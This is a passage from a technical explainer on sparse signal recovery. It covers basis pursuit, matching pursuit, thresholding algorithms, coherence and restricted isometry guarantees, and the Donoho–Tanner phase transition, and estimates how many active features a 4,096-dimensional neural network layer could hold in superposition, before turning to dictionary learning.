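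The null space of A is the set of vectors v with Av = 0. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) explains when a sparse solution is unique using the spark of A, the smallest number of feature directions that are linearly dependent. The term comes from *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003). The difference between two distinct solutions lies in the null space, so it has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark, and the two solutions together must have at least that many active features. If the number of active features in one solution is less than half the spark, then every other solution has more than half the spark.

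Directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution have a spark of d + 1 with probability 1. In 4,096 dimensions, any x with at most 2,048 active features is therefore the unique sparsest solution.

The example has a spark of 4, so uniqueness is guaranteed only when one feature is active. With two active features, uniqueness depends on their values. The inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, √3) both produce h = (1, 1, 0), so no decoder can determine from h which input occurred.

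Uniqueness also doesn't give us a way to find the solution. Checking every set of ten features out of a million would take about 3 × 10⁵³ tests. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Minimising the sum of absolute values

Among all x that satisfy h = Ax, basis pursuit chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, Σ|x_i|, rather than the one with the fewest active features. In *Decoding noisy messages*, Liberti (2022) writes this as a linear program, a type of problem with efficient solvers. The program adds a variable s_i for each feature and minimises Σs_i subject to Ax = h and −s_i ≤ x_i ≤ s_i.

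In the example, the sum is

|1 + t| + 2|t| + |2 − √3 t|

which equals 3 at t = 0. A small positive t raises it by (3 − √3)t, or 1.27t, and a small negative t raises it by (1 + √3)|t|, or 2.73|t|. The sum is a convex function of t, so it can't drop below 3 further away. Basis pursuit returns (1, 0, 0, 2), the true values.

Minimising the sum of squares would not have worked, because it gives t = 0.41 and the values (1.41, 0.41, 0.41, 1.29), with all four features active. Small values add very little to a sum of squares, so the best solution spreads some activity over every feature. In a sum of absolute values, the first small increase in a feature's magnitude adds as much as any later increase of the same size.

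### The null space condition

The same comparison works for any dictionary. Let S be the support of x, and let v be a nonzero vector in the null space. Moving from x to x + v can lower the sum on S by at most Σ_{i∈S}|v_i|, and it raises the sum outside S by exactly Σ_{i∉S}|v_i|. Basis pursuit therefore recovers every k-sparse x if

Σ_{i∈S} |v_i| < Σ_{i∉S} |v_i|

for every set S of k features and every nonzero v in the null space. This is the null space condition. It is also necessary. If some v violates it on a set S, take x to be −v on S and zero elsewhere. Then x + v is a different solution whose sum is no larger.

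In the example, every null vector is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, −√3). The largest entry of this vector is 1.73 in absolute value and the other three add up to 3, so basis pursuit recovers any single active feature. The absolute values of the two largest entries add up to 2.73 and the other two add up to only 2, so basis pursuit fails on some inputs with two active features. One such input is (1, 0, 0, −2), for which it returns (0, −1, −1, −0.27), whose absolute values add up to 2.27 instead of 3.

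The condition has to cover every combination of signs, so it is stricter than some inputs require. In this example, if no feature value is negative, basis pursuit succeeds whenever at least one of the three axis features is inactive, so it recovers some inputs with three active features, such as (1, 1, 0, 2).

### Choosing features one at a time

Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids the linear program. It keeps a list of selected features, initially empty, and a residual r, initially equal to h. For unit-length directions, it repeats these steps:

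1. Compute a_i · r for every feature and add the feature with the largest absolute value to the list.
2. Find the values of the listed features that fit h best in the least-squares sense.
3. Subtract that fit from h to get the new residual, and stop if it is small enough.

In the example, feature 4 has the largest readout, 2.58, so the algorithm selects it first. Subtracting 2.58a₄ leaves the residual r = (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). The readouts of the residual are 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 and 0, so the algorithm selects feature 1 next. Least squares on features 1 and 4 then gives coefficients of exactly 1 and 2, and the residual is zero.

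Plain matching pursuit skips the least-squares step, so it revises a feature's estimated value only if it selects that feature again. The lecture notes *Random Projections and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* describe this version and treat the least-squares step as an optional refinement. In this example, plain matching pursuit would alternate between features 4 and 1, and the error would shrink by a factor of three with every two selections without ever reaching zero.

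The two main methods can disagree, and neither is always the better one:

| True values | Basis pursuit | Orthogonal matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0, 2) |
| (1, 0, 0, −2) | (0, −1, −1, −0.27) | (1, 0, 0, −2) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 1.73) |

In the last row, features 1 and 2 together give feature 4 a readout of 1.15, higher than their own readouts of 1. The greedy algorithm therefore selects feature 4 first and then needs feature 3 to correct the mistake.

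Orthogonal matching pursuit takes on the order of kdm operations. For ten active features among a million in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations. This is a lot for one activation vector, but far less than the 3 × 10⁵³ possible sets of ten features.

### Repeated thresholding

Two other algorithms correct all the feature values at once. Iterative soft thresholding minimises a combination of the reconstruction error and the sum of absolute values:

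½‖h − Ax‖² + λ Σ|x_i|

Starting from x = 0, it computes the residual h − Ax, multiplies it by Aᵀ to get a readout for every feature, and adds τ times these readouts to x. It then moves every value towards zero by τλ and sets any value smaller than that to zero. In one formula,

x ← soft(x + τAᵀ(h − Ax), τλ)

The step size τ must not be too large. In the example, τ = 1/2 is safe, and with λ = 0.1 the first iteration gives (1.03, 0.53, 0.53, 1.24). Features 2 and 3 then shrink and reach zero at the 36th iteration. The values settle at (0.94, 0, 0, 1.94), where the support is correct but the nonzero values are slightly too small. A smaller λ reduces this bias, but the inactive features take longer to reach zero.

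Iterative hard thresholding makes the same correction but, as Vompa describes it, then keeps the k values that are largest in absolute value. It doesn't shrink them:

x ← keep_k(x + τAᵀ(h − Ax))

With k = 2 and τ = 1/2, the first iteration gives (1.08, 0, 0, 1.29), which already has the correct support. Later iterations approach (1, 0, 0, 2) and eventually reduce the error by about a fifth each time. The drawback is having to choose k in advance.

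The first iteration of either algorithm, starting from x = 0, is a linear readout followed by a threshold. Later iterations improve on this by applying the readout to the residual, which excludes the interference that the current estimate already accounts for.

### What coherence guarantees

The null space condition is hard to check directly, but the coherence μ gives a simple sufficient condition. Suppose the directions have unit length and Av = 0. Taking the inner product of Av with a_i gives

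v_i = −Σ_{j≠i} (a_i · a_j) v_j

so |v_i| is at most μ times the sum of the other absolute values. No entry can then hold more than a share μ/(1 + μ) of the total Σ|v_j|. Any k entries hold less than half of it if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

and the null space condition follows. Donoho and Elad proved that basis pursuit recovers every x with this many active features.

Tropp's *Greed is Good* shows that the same bound guarantees that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the support of x. Let M be the largest absolute value in x. The readout of the feature with that value is at least M(1 − (k − 1)μ) in absolute value, and the readout of an inactive feature is at most Mkμ. When the bound holds, the active feature's readout is larger, so the algorithm selects an active feature. The new residual is again a combination of active directions only, so the same argument applies to the next selection. A feature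 already selected has a readout of zero and is not selected again, so the algorithm finds the whole support after at most k selections.

When the activation vector contains noise of length at most η, orthogonal matching pursuit still finds the right support if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 − η/(μx_min), where x_min is the smallest magnitude among the active values. Bruckstein and colleagues describe this and similar results as weaker than one would like.

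The bound can be rewritten as (2k − 1)μ < 1, the condition Ivanitskiy and colleagues found for a thresholded readout in an equiangular tight frame. For their 50 directions in 25 dimensions, both guarantees cover three active features, so by this measure optimisation allows no more active features than the threshold does. But optimisation recovers the features' exact values, whatever their sizes and signs, while the threshold only identifies features with values of 0 or 1.

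When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound limits this guarantee, too, to about √d/2 active features, or 32 in 4,096 dimensions.

For some dictionaries this is a real limit. The 262,144 polynomial directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of 1/63, which guarantees recovery of up to 31 active features. This dictionary includes the 64 directions that add up to zero. Setting the features for 32 of those directions to 1 gives the same activation vector as setting the other 32 to −1, so no decoder can recover every input with 32 active features.

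For random directions, which lack this kind of structure, the coherence guarantee is far too pessimistic. Bruckstein and colleagues drew 200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.424, so the guarantee covered only one active feature. For each number of active features, they tested 100 random inputs with normally distributed values. Basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both succeeded with up to 26 active features, and orthogonal matching pursuit did somewhat better overall. Because the inputs were random, the test does not directly measure worst-case performance.

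### The restricted isometry property

To get past √d in the worst case, we need a condition on whole sets of directions instead of pairs. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order k if

(1 − δ_k)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖x‖²

for every k-sparse x, with a constant δ_k below 1. Any k of the feature directions then behave almost like perpendicular axes. If the property holds at order 2k, two different k-sparse inputs can't produce the same h, because their difference is 2k-sparse and A can't send it to zero.

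Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, show that the property also makes basis pursuit work, even with noise. Suppose h = Ax + z, where the noise z has length at most η. Basis pursuit then chooses the x̂ whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, subject to ‖h − Ax̂‖ ≤ η.

Let v = x̂ − x be the error. Both x and x̂ reproduce h to within η, so ‖Av‖ is at most 2η. Since x was also a candidate, x̂ can't have a larger sum of absolute values than x. By the same comparison as in the null space condition, the absolute values of the entries of v outside the support of x add up to no more than those on it.

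An error of this kind can't spread its length evenly over a large number of features. To make that precise, sort the entries outside the support by size and divide them into blocks of 3k. No entry in a block exceeds the average of the block before it. From this it follows that the lengths of all blocks after the first add up to at most 1/√3 times the length of v on the support. Call the support and the first block together the main part of v. It has at most 4k entries, so A nearly preserves its length, and the remaining blocks can cancel only some of it:

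‖Av‖ ≥ [√(1 − δ_4k) − √((1 + δ_3k)/3)] · ‖v_main‖

The bracket is positive if δ_3k + 3δ_4k < 2. In that case a small Av requires a small v, and the error satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ C·η

with C about 8.8 when δ_4k = 1/5. Without noise, η is zero and recovery is exact.

No decoder could do much better against arbitrary noise. Even if the support were known in advance, a least-squares fit to the active features would have an error of about η.

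Real inputs may also have many features that are slightly active. Candes and colleagues cover this case with a second term. The error is then at most

C₁η + C₂ · (sum of all but the k largest absolute values)/√k

with C₁ about 12 and C₂ about 8.8, again at δ_4k = 1/5. For example, suppose 25 features have the value 1 and a thousand others have the value 0.001. The small values add up to 1, so they contribute at most 8.8/5, or about 1.8, to the error of a vector of length 5. That bound is loose, since setting all the small values to zero would cause an error of only 0.03. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, nevertheless show that recovery from random projections is, in a certain sense, as accurate as any set of d measurements allows.

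In *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (2008), Candes later gave a simpler condition for stable recovery, δ_2k < √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For unit vectors, δ₂ equals the coherence, which is 0.577 in the three-dimensional example, so the condition doesn't guarantee recovery of even one active feature there, although the null space condition does.

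### Why random directions have the property

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma approximately preserves lengths for a finite set of vectors, but there are infinitely many k-sparse vectors. In *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008) use a covering argument to extend the guarantee to all of them.

They start from the concentration bound behind the lemma, which also holds if the entries of A are random signs divided by √d. For any fixed x, the probability that A changes the squared length of x by a fraction ε or more is at most 2 exp(−c₀(ε)d), where c₀(ε) = ε²/4 − ε³/6.

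The unit vectors with a fixed support of size k form a sphere in k dimensions. Given a tolerance δ, a list of at most (12/δ)^k points on the sphere is enough to put every point on the sphere within δ/4 of a listed point. By the concentration bound with ε = δ/2, applied to the whole list, A preserves the length of every listed point to within a factor of 1 ± δ/2 with high probability.

The other vectors on the sphere need one more step. Let 1 + s be the largest factor by which A stretches any vector with this support. Any unit vector is the sum of a listed point and a remainder of length at most δ/4, so

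1 + s ≤ (1 + δ/2) + (1 + s)δ/4

Solving for s gives s ≤ δ. A similar calculation shows that A shrinks no vector to less than 1 − δ times its original length.

That settles a single support. There are at most (em/k)^k supports of size k, so by the union bound the probability that any of them fails is at most

2 exp(−c₀(δ/2)d + k[ln(em/k) + ln(12/δ)])

This is tiny once d exceeds a sufficiently large constant times k log(m/k). A single random draw then works for every sparse input, so the guarantee holds in the worst case. The logarithm comes from counting supports, and it is multiplied by k because both the number of supports and the number of points per support grow exponentially with k.

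Krahmer and Ward (2011) prove a partial converse. If a matrix has the restricted isometry property of order k and we flip the sign of each column at random, the new matrix will probably preserve the lengths of the points in any fixed list, as long as the list is not too long relative to k.

Bounding the interference pair by pair would give the √d limit again, because it ignores the cancellation that the concentration bound takes into account. However, the property is hard to verify for a particular matrix. Baraniuk and colleagues point out that a direct check would have to examine every set of k columns, whereas computing μ takes only one pass through the pairs of columns.

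### What the better growth rate is worth

In the worst case, optimisation needs d of order k log(m/k), clearly fewer dimensions than the nearly quadratic number in k that Garg and colleagues proved necessary for linear readouts. For typical inputs the gain is smaller, because a thresholded readout of random directions needs only d of order k log m. Unlike that readout, optimisation works for every support and recovers the values exactly.

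The constants in the proof are very large. For a million features with ten active, Candes's condition requires δ₂₀ < 0.414. With a 1% chance of failure, the union bound then requires about 155,000 dimensions, while the worst-case formula for a linear readout accurate to within 0.5 gave 25,789. The proof for basis pursuit requires fewer dimensions than that formula only above about 50 active features, at which point both require roughly 700,000. The comparison is not quite fair, because basis pursuit is guaranteed to recover exact values and the linear readout only approximate ones. Still, the dimensions required are so large that we can't use this proof to work out how many features a layer of realistic width could hold.

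The large numbers come much more from the method of proof than from the performance of basis pursuit, which recovered 26 active features from 100 dimensions in the earlier test. Liberti complains that such theorems leave their constants unspecified and provide "a qualitative account, more than a workable recipe".

### The matching lower bound

No dictionary and decoder can improve on k log(m/k) by more than a constant factor if recovery also has to tolerate small deviations from sparsity. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, require that for every x, sparse or not, the estimate x̂ satisfies

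Σ|x_i − x̂_i| ≤ C · (the smallest such error of any k-sparse vector)

The proof for a fixed dictionary is a packing argument. It starts with a collection of inputs that each have exactly k features at value 1, where any two inputs differ in at least k positions. Such a collection can contain about exp(½k ln(m/k)) inputs when m/k is large. Each input is the center of a small ball of possible deviations, with radius k/(3 + 2C) measured by the sum of absolute values.

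The dictionary maps all these balls into one larger region of the d-dimensional activation space. Each image takes up at least a fraction 1/(4 + 2C)^d of that region's volume. If there are more than (4 + 2C)^d balls, two of the images must overlap, and a single activation vector then belongs to two different balls. The decoder gives only one answer for it, which would have to lie within (1 + C)k/(3 + 2C) of both centres. That is less than k/2, but the centres are at least k apart. The number of balls therefore can't exceed (4 + 2C)^d, and taking logarithms gives

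d ≥ c · k log(m/k)

where c depends on C. For a million features, ten of them active and C = 2, the explicit formula gives at least 25 dimensions. The bound doesn't depend on how the decoder works. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes by Tim Roughgarden, notes that it holds even with unlimited computation.

Do Ba and colleagues also show that the bound, including its logarithm, still holds if we draw a new dictionary at random and the decoder has to succeed on each input only three times out of four. To prove this, they build an input from many sparse vectors at different scales, each about a constant factor larger than the last. A decoder that tolerates deviations from sparsity can identify the largest vector, subtract it and move on to the next, so the activation vector must carry enough information to specify all of them.

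The k log(m/k) bound depends on the requirement to tolerate deviations. If every input is exactly k-sparse and there is no noise or rounding, 2k dimensions are enough. Random directions then have a spark of 2k + 1, so each input has a unique sparsest explanation, which an exhaustive search would find however many features there are. Elhage and colleagues therefore implicitly assume that recovery has to be robust when they use k log(m/k) as a limit on superposition.

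The logarithm also depends on storing the features linearly, since a list of the k largest values and their positions takes only about 2k numbers. Vompa notes that a small error in a listed position can turn one feature into another, while a small error in h = Ax usually changes the recovered values only slightly.

Even for linear storage, the deviations have to be unfavourable. If we choose the deviation at random from the same kind of ball, Do Ba and colleagues prove that a constant times k dimensions is enough to tell which input in the collection produced h. A random deviation spreads over all m features, so it is very short and hardly moves the activation vector.

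## The sparsity at which recovery starts to fail

Basis pursuit needs far fewer dimensions than the restricted isometry argument implies. For large random dictionaries, the number needed can be calculated much more precisely from the geometry of polytopes (solids with flat faces).

*Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) describes a recovery problem by two ratios, the number of dimensions per feature (d/m) and the number of active features per dimension (k/d). Suppose the entries of A are independent Gaussians, and d, m and k all grow while the two ratios stay fixed. Basis pursuit then recovers almost every combination of support and signs below a certain curve in the plot of k/d against d/m, and almost none above it. This Donoho–Tanner phase transition concerns decoding with a fixed dictionary, whereas *Emergent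 phases of superposition* (2026) studies changes in what a toy model learns to store.

### Faces that survive projection

The vectors x with Σ|x_i| ≤ 1 form the cross-polytope, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. Its corners are the basis vectors e_i and their negatives. If x has k active features and the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, it lies on a face with k corners, one for each active feature. The corner for feature i is e_i if x_i is positive and −e_i if x_i is negative.

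The dictionary A maps the cross-polytope to a solid in the d-dimensional activation space. If the face containing x lands on the surface of this solid, no input with a smaller sum of absolute values produces the same h. If the face lands inside, we can lengthen h slightly without leaving the solid, so some input with a smaller sum also produces h, and basis pursuit returns the wrong answer. Apart from special arrangements of the directions, basis pursuit therefore recovers x if and only if its face lands on the surface.

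The four directions in three dimensions from the previous section are a small example of this. The cross-polytope in four dimensions has 8 corners, 24 edges and 32 triangles. Its image is an octahedron with a low pyramid on each of two opposite faces, with tips at a₄ and −a₄. This solid has 8 corners, 18 edges and 12 triangles. Basis pursuit therefore recovers every input with one active feature, those with 18 of the 24 combinations of support and signs when two features are active, and those with 12 of the 32 when three are active. One of the six lost edges joins e₁ to −e₄, which is why basis pursuit failed on (1, 0, 0, −2).

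The face depends on which features are active and on their signs, but not on their sizes. Without noise, basis pursuit therefore recovers a feature with value 0.001 as reliably as one with value 1, whereas a thresholded readout easily misses weak features.

If we know that feature values can't be negative, we can minimise Σx_i over nonnegative solutions only. The polytope then has only the basis vectors as corners, and its image is the convex hull of the feature directions without their negatives. Because the hull is built from fewer points, more of the polytope's faces stay on the surface of the image.

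### Most inputs or all of them

Donoho and Tanner calculate one curve for typical inputs, where nearly all faces survive, and a lower one for the worst case, where every face does. With half as many dimensions as features (d/m = 0.5), they give these values of k/d:

| Feature values | Typical case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Either sign | 0.3848 | 0.0894 |
| Nonnegative | 0.5581 | 0.1335 |

With 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 features, basis pursuit recovers typical inputs with up to about 385 active features, and every input with up to about 89. Knowing that the values are nonnegative raises both numbers by nearly half.

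The typical-case curve is a proven boundary between success and failure. Below the worst-case curve, every face survives with overwhelming probability, but failure above it is less certain. The average number of lost faces grows without limit there, but a few very bad matrices could account for the large average. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) describes it as an open question whether a sharp worst-case transition exists, and where, when k grows in proportion to the dimension.

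Bruckstein and colleagues tested 200 directions in 100 dimensions and reliably recovered up to 26 active features. The typical-case curve puts the limit higher, at about 38. The transition is gradual with so few features, so some failures below the curve are expected.

### About 370 active features

Models usually have far more hypothesised features than dimensions. For small d/m, Donoho and Tanner prove that both typical-case curves approach

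k/d ≈ 1/(2 ln(m/d))

or equivalently d ≈ 2k ln(m/d). They also show that the curves still apply when m grows much faster than d, as long as ln m remains small compared with d. The approximation is already close when d/m is between 0.001 and 0.01.

With d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, d/m is 0.0041, which is within that range. The logarithm of m/d is 5.50, so

k ≈ 4,096/(2 × 5.50) ≈ 372

or roughly 370 active features. The number of features has only a modest effect. With ten million features the full curve gives about 270 active ones, and with 100,000 it gives about 600.

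For the worst case, the corresponding approximation is k/d ≈ 1/(2e ln(m/(d√π))). This gives 153 active features, but Donoho and Tanner note that the approximation approaches the true curve slowly from above. Their full expression gives about 107, which is still more than ten times what the restricted isometry argument could guarantee at this width.

For the same d and m, the guarantee for a linear readout covered 26 active features on a support fixed in advance. When k features are active with value 1, a linear readout of random directions has typical interference of √(k/d), which is 0.30 for k = 373. About 460 inactive features then have readouts above 1, but only half of the active ones do, so no cutoff can separate the two groups. Basis pursuit can separate them because it requires all the values together to reproduce h.

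The estimate of 370 assumes that h = Ax holds exactly, with no noise and no weakly active features beyond the k counted. It also assumes a random dictionary, inputs that are independent of it, and as much computation per input as the decoder needs. For a million features, the decoder must solve a linear program with at least a million variables for every activation vector.

### Approximate message passing

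A faster algorithm reaches the same boundary and also makes it easier to see where the boundary comes from. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, describe approximate message passing, a modification of iterative soft thresholding. Starting with x = 0 and r = h, it repeats two steps:

x ← soft(x + Aᵀr, threshold)

r ← h − Ax + (n/d) · (previous r)

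Here n is the number of nonzero entries in the new x. The last term is the only essential difference from ordinary iterative thresholding. Every iteration uses the same dictionary, so errors in one estimate are correlated with the interference in the next. The last term cancels this correlation to a good approximation, so x + Aᵀr behaves like the true feature values plus fresh Gaussian noise.

Let s be the standard deviation of that noise. In the first iteration, the noise is the ordinary interference of a linear readout, with s² = k/d if the active values are all ±1. State evolution is a formula that predicts s² in each later iteration from its previous value. It began as a heuristic argument backed by numerical evidence, according to *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* (2011). Bayati and Montanari then proved in *The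 dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (2010) that it is exact for Gaussian matrices in the limit of large dimensions.

To see how the formula works, set the threshold to t times s and suppose that s has become small compared with the active values. There are two sources of error:

- Each active feature keeps its noise, with variance s², and loses ts to the threshold. Its mean squared error is s²(1 + t²).
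- An inactive feature contributes only when its noise exceeds the threshold. Its mean squared error is s²w(t), where w(t) = 2[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)]. Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −t.

Each feature's error interferes with the other readouts, adding its square divided by d to their variance. The new noise variance is therefore qs², with

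q = [k(1 + t²) + (m − k)w(t)]/d

If q is below 1, the noise shrinks towards zero and recovery becomes exact, but if q is above 1 for every choice of t, the algorithm never reaches exact recovery. The boundary is where the smallest q over all t equals 1, and it coincides with the typical-case curve for values of either sign. At d/m = 0.5 the formula gives k/d = 0.386, very close to Donoho and Tanner's 0.3848.

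In the example with a million features, the best threshold near the boundary is t = 2.9, and

q ≈ 9.41k/4,096 + 0.144

This reaches 1 at k ≈ 373, almost exactly the number from the logarithmic approximation. If the values are nonnegative, inactive features can produce errors in only one direction, so w(t) halves and the boundary moves to about 421.

The logarithm comes from the choice of t. A higher threshold increases the error on the active features, so the best one is just high enough to keep the error from a million inactive features from dominating the total. For very large m/d, that requires t² to be about 2 ln(m/d). The inactive term then becomes negligible and q is approximately 2k ln(m/d)/d. *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) connects the location of the boundary to minimax denoising, the problem of choosing a denoising rule to minimize its error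 on the least favourable signal.

With 200 active features, q is 0.60, so each iteration removes about 40% of the noise variance, and 27 iterations reduce it by a factor of a million. With 350 active features, the same reduction takes about 260 iterations. Each iteration multiplies by A and Aᵀ, which takes roughly eight billion multiplications. The linear readout takes half as many multiplications as one iteration.

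In the companion paper of the same title, the final output of the algorithm corresponds to a fixed point of state evolution, a value of s² that the update leaves unchanged. This lets us work out what happens when the activation vector itself contains noise. If each coordinate of h has independent noise of variance σ², state evolution becomes

s² ← σ² + qs²

and s² settles at σ²/(1 − q), provided this is still small compared with the active values. Recovery is then only approximate, and its accuracy gets worse as k approaches the boundary. In the example, the final noise variance is about 2.5σ² with 200 active features and 19σ² with 350. At 373 the formula gives an infinite value, meaning that even slight noise ruins the estimate. A real decoder would therefore have to operate well below 370, by a margin that depends on the noise.

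### Other random matrices

Donoho and Tanner's proofs apply to Gaussian matrices, but the location of the transition seems to depend very little on that assumption. The later paper *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (Donoho and Tanner, 2009) compares Gaussian matrices with eight other kinds. Some have independent entries, such as random signs or random zeros and ones. Others are far more structured, with randomly chosen rows of a Fourier-type or Hadamard matrix, or sparse binary columns that each contain a fixed number of ones.

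The experiment ran 2,948,000 optimisations and used 6.8 years of processor time. Each run used a random support, with nonzero values drawn uniformly from [0, 1] or [−1, 1], and counted as a success if the solution matched the true values to six digits. The largest problems had 1,600 features. For every kind of matrix, the points where half the runs succeeded lay almost exactly on the Gaussian curves.

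Statistical tests found small differences at finite sizes, so Donoho and Tanner reject the idea that success rates are identical. Both the differences and the width of the transition zone shrank as m grew, in line with 1/√m. For a given d/m, the transition should therefore be 25 times narrower with a million features than with 1,600.

Donoho and Tanner also report an earlier simulation with 200 variables in which forward stepwise regression failed close to the same curve. That method adds one variable at a time, much like orthogonal matching pursuit, so the boundary is at least roughly relevant to greedy decoders too.

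They could not say exactly which matrices share the transition. A matrix A whose entries are all 1 does not, because all its feature directions are the same and recovery fails. The matrices they tested, though not all made of independent entries, had what they call "a certain air of 'orthogonality'". A trained dictionary in which related features have similar directions may lack that property, so universality gives some reason to try the Gaussian curve on a neural network but doesn't establish that it applies.

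### The limit for any decoder

The 370 figure is a limit on basis pursuit and on approximate message passing with soft thresholds. An unrestricted decoder could recover inputs with many more active features. If inputs are exactly k-sparse, an exhaustive search needs only k + 1 random dimensions for almost every input, because a wrong set of k directions can produce h only for exceptional feature values. In 4,096 dimensions, it would recover almost every input with 4,095 active features and every input with 2,048.

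Most of the gap between 370 and 4,095 is therefore due to the choice of decoder. *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing* shows that a version of message passing can approach the higher limit efficiently. It uses a matrix designed so that the size of its entries varies from block to block, and a denoising rule that exploits the distribution of feature values. The matrix design lets the algorithm solve part of the problem first and then work outwards. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such a matrix, and exhaustive search is infeasible for a million features, so neither 2,048 nor 4,095 is a realistic estimate of what one could read from a network.

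### Placing neural networks on the diagram

Several recent papers compare neural networks with a recovery boundary, but they mostly use a simpler formula, d = k ln(m/k), which leaves out the constant. Klindt and colleagues plot this boundary for the widths of word2vec, CLIP and a LLaMA model with 6.7 billion parameters, and state that they omit the constants. Their curves show which combinations of m and k would be recoverable at each width. They don't measure m or k for these models, so the curves don't show which side of the boundary each model is on. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the simplified formula allows about 545 active features, nearly 50% more than the Donoho–Tanner curve allows.

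In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that with a million features, 100 of them active, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. They conclude that a typical transformer width of 4,096 is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

Both m and k are guesses, and the formulas set unspecified constants to 1. For these values, basis pursuit with random directions would need about 1,310 dimensions, and with 920 it could recover only about 66 active features. The first half of the conclusion still holds, since 1,310 is well below 4,096. The figure of 20,000 is much less certain, because Garg and colleagues' linear lower bound has an unknown constant that could be far from 1.

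With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses m and k, so neither has to be guessed. In Liu and colleagues' simulations with 1,024 features, 32 of them active, k ln(m/k) is 111 dimensions. The Gaussian transition is at about 148 dimensions for values of either sign and 123 for nonnegative values, but the Gaussian curve doesn't strictly apply because they trained the dictionaries together with the decoders. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran tests with known features. Given the true dictionary, an accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tried, even for combinations absent from the training data.

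*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) uses a diagram whose axes are the strength of the sparsity penalty, the number of units in the autoencoder, and the fraction of features that are active only when a particular other feature is active. Its synthetic data can still be placed on the Donoho–Tanner diagram. The data have 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight features active at a time and fewer when the features are nested, so d/m = 0.25 and k/d is at most about 0.125.

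At d/m = 0.25, the curve allows about 17 active features, or 23 if the values are nonnegative, as they are in this experiment. The transition is gradual with only 256 features, but a decoder that knew the dictionary should still recover nearly every input. Yet none of the 200 autoencoders that Plascencia trained under the main protocol found the full dictionary. They reconstructed the activation vectors almost perfectly, but activated at least ten times too many units, and most of their directions were far from the true ones. Being below the curve therefore guarantees little to an observer who must first learn the feature directions. Plascencia presents the result as a gap between what is recoverable in principle and what this training procedure achieves.

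## Learning the feature directions from data

All the decoders described so far need the dictionary A, but for a trained network we have only activation vectors h₁, …, h_N, one per input. We must estimate the directions and the feature values together. Researchers call this problem sparse coding or dictionary learning.

### The sparse coding objective

Let B be the estimated dictionary, with columns b₁, …, b_m, and let x̂_j be the estimated feature values for the j-th activation vector. Sparse coding minimises

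Σ_j (½‖h_j − Bx̂_j‖² + λ‖x̂_j‖₁), where every b_i has length 1

Here ‖x̂_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x̂_j, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. When B is fixed, iterative soft thresholding solves this problem.

Without the length constraint, the penalty would not encourage sparsity. Doubling every column of B and halving every feature value leaves Bx̂ unchanged but halves the penalty, and repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as we like without making any feature inactive. We also need to limit the number of columns, because with one column per activation vector, every input could have its own direction and a single active feature.

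The objective is also not convex. Flipping the sign of every direction and every value gives an equally good solution, but the average of the two solutions is all zeros and reconstructs nothing.

### Alternating between values and directions

Each half of the problem is manageable on its own, so the standard algorithms alternate:

1. Hold the directions fixed and infer sparse values for every activation vector, for example by basis pursuit.
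2. Hold the values fixed and choose the directions that give the smallest squared error.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 work on natural images started this line of research. K-SVD, a popular later version that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, updates one direction at a time. It takes the inputs that use that direction, subtracts what the other directions contribute to them, and replaces the direction with the single one that best fits the remainder.

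Alternation can get stuck at a poor dictionary. Suppose three dimensions hold three features, with a₁ and a₂ at 60° to each other and a₃ perpendicular to both. Each input has one active feature of value 1, and the algorithm may use one dictionary direction per input. The dictionary starts with b₁ halfway between a₁ and a₂, and with b₂ and b₃ both equal to a₃. Inference assigns the inputs from features 1 and 2 to b₁, and the best single direction for those inputs together is halfway between a₁ and a₂, so neither step changes anything. The dictionary keeps one blend and one duplicate, and it loses a quarter of the squared length of every input from features 1 and 2.

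Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, ran simulations with 10 to 60 dimensions and found that K-SVD could end in a local optimum when the features were fairly sparse, even though they kept the best result from five random starts on each problem. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, add that a poor starting dictionary can make basis pursuit behave erratically, though they acknowledge that these methods often work in practice.

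### Image patches and word vectors

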